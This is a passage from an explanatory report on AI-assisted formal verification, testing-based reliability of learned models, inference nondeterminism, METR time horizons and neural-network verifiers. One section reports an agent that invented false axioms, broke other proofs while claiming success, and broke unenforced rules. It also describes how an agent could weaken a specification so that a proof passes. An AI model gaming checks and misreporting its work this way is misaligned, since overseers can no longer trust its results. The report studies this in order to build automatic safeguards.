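| Signal test program (EconoTimes, Clubic) | Secrecy and authenticity of messages between two people | About 6.5 million lines of proof | Four weeks | Not disclosed | Reviewed every specification and about 1 per cent of the codebase | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model; secure cryptographic functions |

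On these figures, SymCrypt needed about 7.5 lines of proof for each line of Rust, compared with 22 for each line of C in seL4. Operating-system kernels are harder to verify than most cryptographic code, so AI and better tools do not explain all of the difference. Ho and colleagues provide a closer comparison from their own work. They once needed about six months to verify a single layer of ML-KEM, but by 2026 an agent could write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week. They warn that the tools and the models both changed throughout the project, and they do not estimate how much each contributed.

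Projects outside cryptography also report large time savings. Lean FRO (2026) describes a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language with ownership rules similar to Rust's. The proof took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That suggests AI made the work four or five times faster, though nobody did the proof without AI to check the estimate.

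In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher asked AI agents to build a small JavaScript engine and then prove that both the engine and the machine code it generates are memory-safe. The engine guesses what types of value a program will use and generates fast code for those types, so a wrong guess could make the code misuse memory. A coordinating agent divided the work among 22 others, usually about six at a time, and agents made 1,395 of the project's 1,411 changes. The project took four weeks, which *SafeJIT* calls its most important result because nobody had doubted that such a small engine could be verified.

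### When agents claimed proofs they did not have

De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true when the theorem and axioms are fixed and the checker is sound. Sun and colleagues found that an agent with enough freedom could change what it was proving.

In their earlier campaign, the researchers removed the proofs from curve25519-dalek and told an agent to replace them without adding axioms or breaking other modules. The agent reported success on 97.1 per cent of the verification conditions. The researchers audited the result by hand and found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had made up, and all but one of those axioms were false for some inputs. In 5 other cases, its changes had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. Verus had accepted all of this work because it checked one module at a time and assumed every axiom was true.

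An agent can also weaken the specification. In the remainder example, a model that had rounded R down could change the condition x < 2 × 3,329 to x < 3,329. The proof would then pass because the new condition excludes the one failing input, but it also excludes half the inputs that the rest of the program may supply.

Over 451 rounds, the agent had broken every rule at least once except the ban on changing the specification, which was the only rule that a program enforced. The researchers concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is an automatic check outside the agent's control. CryptoProver now has eight gates, which reject new axioms, changes to fixed specifications and damage to other modules, among other things. One stops the agent from copying the old proof from the project's history.

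The researchers traced the made-up axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work. When they started the same model afresh, it found and proved correct versions of all 11 statements for $45, so the false claims did not usually come from a lack of ability. Success depended partly on how the researchers organised the work. Someone judging an AI-written proof has to check which axioms it uses and which theorem it proves, as well as whether the checker accepts it.

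### Who decides what to prove

Once AI does most of the proving, people spend more of their time on specifications. The DeepMind team, quoted in Tom's Hardware, put most of its effort into them and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

All the projects in the table started with much of this question answered. Zlib has a published format and a test suite. SymCrypt implements government and internet standards. Curve25519-dalek already had contracts from an earlier verification, and DeepMind could build on earlier formal work on Signal. SafeJIT had no such standard, but its goal was memory safety, which means much the same for every program.

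Translating even a published standard into formal language takes care. Ho and colleagues copy the published algorithms into Lean almost line by line, so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. They don't simplify the Lean text, even where that would make the proofs easier. They run it on official test cases, then prove properties it should have if it is correct, such as that decryption reverses encryption. ML-KEM's decryption can fail with a very small probability, and the team also proved that the failure rate is within the limit stated in the standard. Agents help write these specifications, but Ho and colleagues say the work still needs expert design and review.

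*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a mistake that such a review caught. The project used AI agents to translate research papers into Lean. In one protocol, two people called Alice and Bob each hold a string of digits and have to produce a shared secret key. An agent defined the key as a function of both strings. Neither person has both strings, so nobody could carry out the protocol. Lean accepted the definition because the function is well defined. Human reviewers noticed the problem because they knew what the definition was for.

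If the same AI writes the specification and the proof, a misunderstanding can enter both, and the checker will not find it. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired his team wanted to avoid this, which he compared to an AI sitting an exam it had set itself. Models helped DeepMind draft the specifications, but experts reviewed every one.

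The team also put two old bugs back into copies of the program to test whether the specifications would exclude them. The system proved that each faulty version violated one of the security theorems. The specifications could still miss a kind of fault that has never occurred in Signal.

Developers can avoid writing a specification if they already have a correct program. De Moura suggests starting with a slow program that is obviously correct, then having AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same results. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) tried this with existing programs. Agents produced faster versions together with proofs of equivalence. Whole applications gained less speed than single functions, and four of the test scenarios did not improve. A program made this way keeps any bugs in the original, because the proof requires both to behave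 the same way.

Even a careful specification can omit some requirements. De Moura gives the example of encryption code that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker learn about the key by timing the code. He argues that a formal proof would catch this, but the proof would have to cover timing, and Ho and colleagues' proofs cover only the code's results. The engineers wrote the Rust code in a style meant to prevent timing leaks, and SymCrypt relies on separate tests of the compiled program to look for them.

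### Keeping proofs valid as code changes

A proof covers one version of a program. One small change to seL4 took about a person-year of further proof work, and a company that updates its product every week could not do that much work for each update.

AI can reduce this work because repairing a proof is the same kind of task as writing one. The checker reports which steps no longer work, and the agent replaces them. Ho and colleagues say that agents took over much of the tedious work of updating their proofs as SymCrypt's code and the tools changed. This also let them reword theorems to be clearer for reviewers, even when that meant redoing proofs. They do not report how often repairs failed or needed help from a person.

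Signal already checks some proofs as part of its normal development, as Cryspen, a verification company that works with Signal, describes in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. Each change to SPQR, a part of the protocol designed to withstand quantum computers, triggers an automatic check of a set of proofs, which reports an error if the change could, for example, make the program crash. Cryspen says that Signal's engineers can maintain and extend these proofs. The company has an interest in the method's success, but it acknowledges that the proofs cover only the core of SPQR and that verifying all of Signal's code is still some way off.

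De Moura warns that proofs which depend on a solver often break after an update to the solver. An agent may be able to repair them, but each repair takes time and money.

When requirements change, somebody has to decide on the new specification before an agent can repair anything. An agent allowed to edit the specification could make a failed proof pass by removing the requirement that the new code violates. Teams that automate repairs therefore need the same protection against changed specifications that CryptoProver has.

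### Kleppmann's forecast one year on

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. By late November 2026, much of his reasoning had held up, but formal verification was not yet mainstream.

He was right that proofs would become easier to produce. In several projects, work that took experts months now takes days or weeks, at least where a good specification exists. He also expected the difficulty to shift to stating what a program should do, and DeepMind found that it did. He was right, too, that a checker would make up for a model's errors, provided that something outside the model's control protects the theorem and the axioms.

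Most of the evidence for wider use still comes from demonstrations. DeepMind verified Signal as a research project and has not disclosed the cost. According to Clubic, it has not said whether it will offer the tool to companies. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on much larger programs. Morrison's zlib conversion was also an experiment. The clearest cases of routine use are the deployed parts of SymCrypt and Signal's automatic checks on SPQR. De Moura adds Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may access what, which the company verified with Lean. Most of SymCrypt's algorithms are still in C and assembly language.

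These are also the programs that were always most attractive to verify. Cryptographic code is short, rarely changes purpose, follows a published standard and can do great harm if it is wrong. An ordinary business application usually has none of these features.

Proofs are also still expensive. The AI work on the Bun port cost about 31 cents for each line of the original code, while proofs for SymCrypt cost a few dollars for each line of Rust. The tasks are very different, but the figures suggest that proving code still costs several times as much as having AI write it, even without the cost of the specification. Kleppmann's original point about incentives, that bugs cost less than proofs, therefore still applies to most software.

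## Why learned software behaves probabilistically

Every proof described so far started from a precise specification. For many jobs nobody can write such a specification, so developers train a model on examples instead. Learned software is unpredictable mostly because it is built this way, and partly because of how companies run the models.

### Examples in place of a specification

To train a speech recogniser, a developer collects recordings x₁ to xₙ with the correct words y₁ to yₙ, and chooses a loss function L, which measures how bad an output is. Training then looks for weights w that make the average loss small:

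(1/n) × [L(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f_w is the model with weights w. Many models give each possible answer a probability, and a common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 3.0 if p is 0.05.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 recordings are in a common accent and 10 are in a rare one. Model A gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 on every recording, so it always picks the right word, and its average loss is 0.105. Model B gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 in the common accent but 0.05 in the rare one, where it puts most of the remaining probability on a single wrong word. B's average loss is 0.081, so training favours B, even though B gets every recording in the rare accent wrong and would fail a specification that required the correct word for all recordings.

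Developers accept probabilistic behavior because they often can't write the program any other way. A digital photograph of a cat consists of millions of numbers. If the cat moves slightly or the light fades, nearly all of those numbers change, but the photograph still shows a cat. Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies cats from the numbers, though almost anyone can label a few thousand photographs. Similarly, a question may have too many good answers to list, but people can judge the answers they see.

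Haber says in *What Makes Building Safe AI So Hard?* that the hard part of ordinary programming is understanding the problem and translating it into logic. Machine learning, he says, lets developers skip this step, but they lose what he calls contracts, the statements of what each component will return for a given input.

### What a test score justifies

Without a contract, developers estimate how often the model fails. They set aside test cases that played no part in training and count the failures. Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that shows how far this count can mislead them. For n cases drawn independently from the distribution D,

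Pr[|observed failure rate − true failure rate| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 cases, the right-hand side is 0.05 when t is about 0.014. If the model fails on 200 of them, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate on D is within 1.4 percentage points of 2 per cent. Methods that use the low failure rate narrow the range to about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. To make Hoeffding's margin ten times smaller, the developers would need a hundred times as many cases.

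The bound also assumes that the developers did not use the test to choose the model. If they test fifty models and keep the best, luck may explain part of its score. To be 95 per cent confident about all fifty at once, they have to widen the margin from 1.4 to 1.9 points.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model fails with probability p on each case, it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, the developers need this to be at most 0.05, which gives:

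n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

By the statistical rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developers need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failure.

Without a specification to check outputs against, a person may also have to judge whether each one is right. At ten seconds each, 3 million judgements would take about 8,300 hours.

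### The limits of reliability testing

Some uses require far lower failure rates. A frequently quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

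In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability at this level. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

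One way to estimate reliability is to fix bugs as testing finds them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which six bug fixes cut one program's failure rate from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the target is about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

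Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a program run without failing. If the person starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It would need a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer could start with more confidence, for example because the developers' earlier products were reliable, but would then need strong evidence that the new product resembles the old ones.

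The limit varies from system to system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the same demonstration takes only 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one. Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers now allow much longer simulated tests. It then matters more whether the simulation and the judging of its results can be trusted.

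These arguments were about ordinary programs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that such a program is either correct or incorrect on each input, and that its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. The same is true of the film-review classifier. But engineers can inspect source code and prove things about it, while running a learned model is the main source of evidence about most of what it does. Haber contrasts learned models with aircraft autopilots, which he says do not fail even once in a billion flight hours. No test before the autopilots entered service could have established that figure.

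### When the inputs change

A test result applies only to the distribution D that supplied the test cases. Suppose a company tests a model that answers customers' questions. Ninety-five per cent of the questions are about orders, and the model gets 1 per cent of these wrong. The rest are about refunds, and it gets 20 per cent of these wrong. Its overall failure rate is 1.95 per cent. The company then recalls a product, and half the questions are now about refunds. The same model's failure rate rises to 10.5 per cent.

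Hoeffding's bound still holds for the old mixture of questions, but it does not apply to the questions customers ask now. A larger test would only have measured performance on the old mixture more precisely. If the recall leads customers to ask a kind of question that the test did not include, the company cannot recalculate the rate as above.

Ordinary software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an operating system's reliability differed greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. But a programmer can often read the source code to see how the program handles a new kind of input, whereas with a learned model someone usually has to collect new examples and test again.

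### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. The most familiar reason is sampling, which means the system picks each token at random according to its probability. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the system turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0 the system always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text.

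Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

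The cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Servers process requests from many users together, in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the size of the batch affects the model's arithmetic. With a single request, the chip may split a sum between two processors, which calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough work, so one of them adds a, b, c and d in order. The results can differ in the last digits. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice. The text a user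 receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the chip add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the first version of the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version lowered it to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its own version.

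Repeatable answers can also slow the server for users who have not asked for them. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Their system processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to a fixed size, so the chip always divides the work the same way. It handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than the earlier fix. They promise identical answers only on the same hardware and software, because a new chip or an updated library may add numbers in a different order.

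Users who rent a model also depend on the company that runs it, which may change the weights, the hidden instructions or the software around the model without telling them. A user who repeats an old test may then be testing a different system. Companies also withdraw models. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recalculated its results with a new set of tasks but covered only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated earlier, partly because some were no longer available.

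A user can also change the answer by changing the wording. "Who was Richard Feynman?" and "Tell me about Richard Feynman" mean much the same thing, but the model receives them as different sequences of tokens, and nothing in training guarantees that both answers will contain the same facts.

### Repeatable but still unpredictable

Fixing the order of addition makes the model deterministic but not predictable. Without running the model, nobody could have worked out whether the answer would say Queens or New York City. Getting the same answer to one prompt a thousand times also doesn't guarantee how the model will answer the next prompt.

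Repeatability helps engineers reproduce faults and makes comparisons between models fairer. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on a task differed by up to 70 per cent between supposedly deterministic runs of the same hosted model.

But removing the variation does not remove errors. A deterministic model that gets a question wrong will get it wrong every time, whereas a model that samples its answers may get it right on another attempt. Answers can also vary without being wrong. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

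### Errors over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 of them without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.99 per cent of its steps right. Butler and Finelli apply the same formula to a control program that handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours.

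The calculation treats every error as fatal, but an agent can often notice a mistake, for example when a test fails or a type checker rejects its code. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent. The agent can recover only if something reveals the error, and a misunderstood request may not produce an error message as broken code does.

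Errors also tend to cluster, as failed attempts at a proof do. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on the easy half of its tasks but fails at 2 per cent of steps on the hard half. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but it completes about 57 per cent of tasks without an error rather than 37 per cent. The extra successes are all on easy tasks, and it completes only 13 per cent of the hard ones without an error. Errors can also cluster within a task, because an agent reads its own earlier work and may build on a mistake in it. Sun and colleagues traced the false axioms in their verification project to long sessions of this kind.

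METR runs an agent on each task six times, and has direct evidence that successes and failures cluster by task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had an independent 50 per cent chance on every attempt, it would succeed in all six on only one task in 64, and fail in all six equally rarely. A user who runs such an agent again after a failure will often get another failure.

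### The price of reliability

METR uses these tests to estimate time horizons. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates the time people need for a task to the probability that an AI agent completes it. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance. Task length here means the time people take, not the time the agent works.

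For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 50 per cent horizon is at least 16 hours, but the 80 per cent horizon is about 3 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The table adds three earlier models, with figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data in October. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon, and the last column shows this value.

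| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if failures were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at least 5.2 hours |

In each case the measured 80 per cent horizon is shorter than even spacing would imply. This fits the evidence that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others that take people equally long. A short task may still be one of the hard ones, so shortening the work improves reliability less than the simple formula implies. The estimates are rough, though. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

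Many products need far more than 80 per cent reliability. If the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 held at 99 per cent reliability, its time horizon would be about 19 seconds. That figure is only a rough extrapolation, and METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect agent could score no higher than 98 per cent. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability.

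Independent analysts have checked how much METR's method affects its time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation in the analysis. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

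A model's estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new task set in January 2026 raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models were the same. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Coding ability continued to grow exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff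 found none of the designs useful. This fits Karpathy's view that AI advances fastest where an automatic process can score each attempt.

### When one learned part depends on another

Products often combine several learned models, which makes their behaviour even harder to predict. A programmer can replace one sorting program with a faster one without changing the rest of a product, because both meet the same specification. A learned component has no complete specification, so the components that use its output come to depend on what it does, including its mistakes.

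A restaurant might take telephone orders using two models, one to transcribe the calls and another to pick out the dishes. If the first usually writes "fur" when a customer asks for pho, a Vietnamese noodle soup, the second, trained on those transcripts, learns that "fur" means soup. If the restaurant then installs a better transcriber that writes "pho" correctly, soup orders start to go missing, because that word hardly ever appeared in the second model's training data. The product gets worse even though each model may do well on its own test.

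Within a single machine learning model, a change to one input can alter how much weight training gives to all the others. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also warned against training a second model to correct the errors of a first, because any later improvement to the first can then make the whole system less accurate.

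Thinking Machines Lab recently found that small rounding differences can disrupt the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to produce attempts at a task, and another adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts score. Both programs use the same weights but round their sums differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each attempt. In an experiment with mathematics problems, this small difference made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Correcting for the difference mathematically, or making the two programs compute identical probabilities, prevented the collapse.

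The source code around a model can depend on that model in the same way. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and passes it their results. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold for each new model using a small set of practice tasks. It left some of the oldest models out of its new estimates because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold.

Developers might have a second model check the first. If each failed independently on 1 per cent of cases, both would fail together on one case in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason to doubt such independence in 1993, when engineers were having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 2 per cent of cases, and each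 model fails on a random half of those. Each still fails on 1 per cent of all cases, but both fail together on one case in 200, fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Software depended on some unreliable parts before language models. Breunig repeats Omar Khattab's point that any program sending requests over a network has to cope with some of the same uncertainty. He replies that language models vary more, and that many developers used to leave network problems to someone else.

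### Learned components in use

It is hard to measure how much deployed software now runs on learned models. GitHub's 582,000 AI projects in Python include experiments that never reached a customer. A survey of whether companies use AI would count a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same as one whose product calls a model on every request.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary by Naam, compares data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work with forecasts based on METR's tests. OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy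 ones. The comparison mostly leaves out Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data, and it covers work at companies that build AI, not the products other businesses sell.

*LLM-42* describes repeatable operation of language models as largely confined to debugging and verification, and suggests that this may be because it slows them down. This is a judgement by researchers who were proposing a method with less overhead, not a count of products. If it is right, most products built on language models run them in a mode that can give different answers to the same question, because that mode serves more users on the same hardware.

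## What can be guaranteed about a system with a learned model inside

Testing a learned model gives only a statistical guarantee, and only for inputs like those in the test. Developers who want a guarantee for every input can try to prove a property of the network itself, or they can use ordinary code to check each output before anything acts on it.

### Bounding a network's output

A trained network is a fixed function, so a proof about it can have the same "for all" form as a proof about a sorting program. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Suppose a network f correctly gives an image x the label c. The claim is:

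for all x′: if no value in x′ differs from the same value in x by more than ε, then f(x′) = c

If ε is 1/255, each value may change by one brightness step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up, go down or stay the same, the number of altered images has more than 1,400 digits, so nobody can test them all.

The simplest proof method is interval propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and then usually applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust around that image.

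The ranges always include every output the network can produce, so the method is sound, but they are often much too wide. Suppose part of a network computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts y between −1 and 1, although y is always 0. The calculation ignores the fact that both terms come from the same x. Over many layers this looseness builds up until the ranges prove nothing.

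Tighter methods track where each quantity came from. One uses the zonotope, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes as an efficient extension of interval arithmetic. It represents x as ½ + ½e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Since x is never negative here, both terms equal ½ + ½e, and their difference is exactly 0.

If x can range from −1 to 1, ReLU has a bend in the middle, and the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. This gives:

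y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ax

With a = 0 or a = 1, this proves only that y ≤ 1, but with a = ½ it proves that y ≤ ½. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN search for the best slopes with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

The verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is negative, both terms are 0, and otherwise both are x, so y = 0 in either case. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits any case they do not settle, and tries again on each part.

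### Why exact search can take so long

Each neuron whose input can be negative or positive may double the number of cases a verifier has to check. ACAS Xu, an early test for verifiers, is a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which in principle gives 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary, and it handled many of these networks.

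They also proved the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in reasonable time. Most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if none is. A single neuron can therefore represent "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and a layer of them can represent a puzzle made of many such conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

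For this reason, verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. They should never certify a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 did. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect result.

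α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, came first. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

| Networks | Number of weights | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
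|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (turning advice for aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Verifiers originally took from seconds to days on each ACAS Xu problem, and never finished some of them. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

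The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The outputs of transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because transformers multiply varying quantities together. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

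Companies mostly do not publish the size of their best language models, but the open model Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights, about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet16 and 3 million times as many as the competition's transformers. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification tools to be useful, and these results support him.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this makes the network less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, labelled 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it correct under all such changes for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

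The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. They have no similar check for a claim that a property holds, and can show that it is false only if somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. But the designers of that test had removed most of the images with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "robust" would probably have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

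The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI can evidently reduce the work of building a verifier, but verification is still NP-complete.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not analyse the inside of the network, so it works for any network that developers can afford to run many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

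R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter which label is the most likely. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p.

The theorem holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the most common label keeps its majority.

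Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. By the rule of three, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that p is at least 0.997, which gives R ≈ 0.69. An attacker could make a change of size R by altering a single value by more than two-thirds of its range. If the same change were spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image for VGGNet16, each value would change by less than half a step of brightness.

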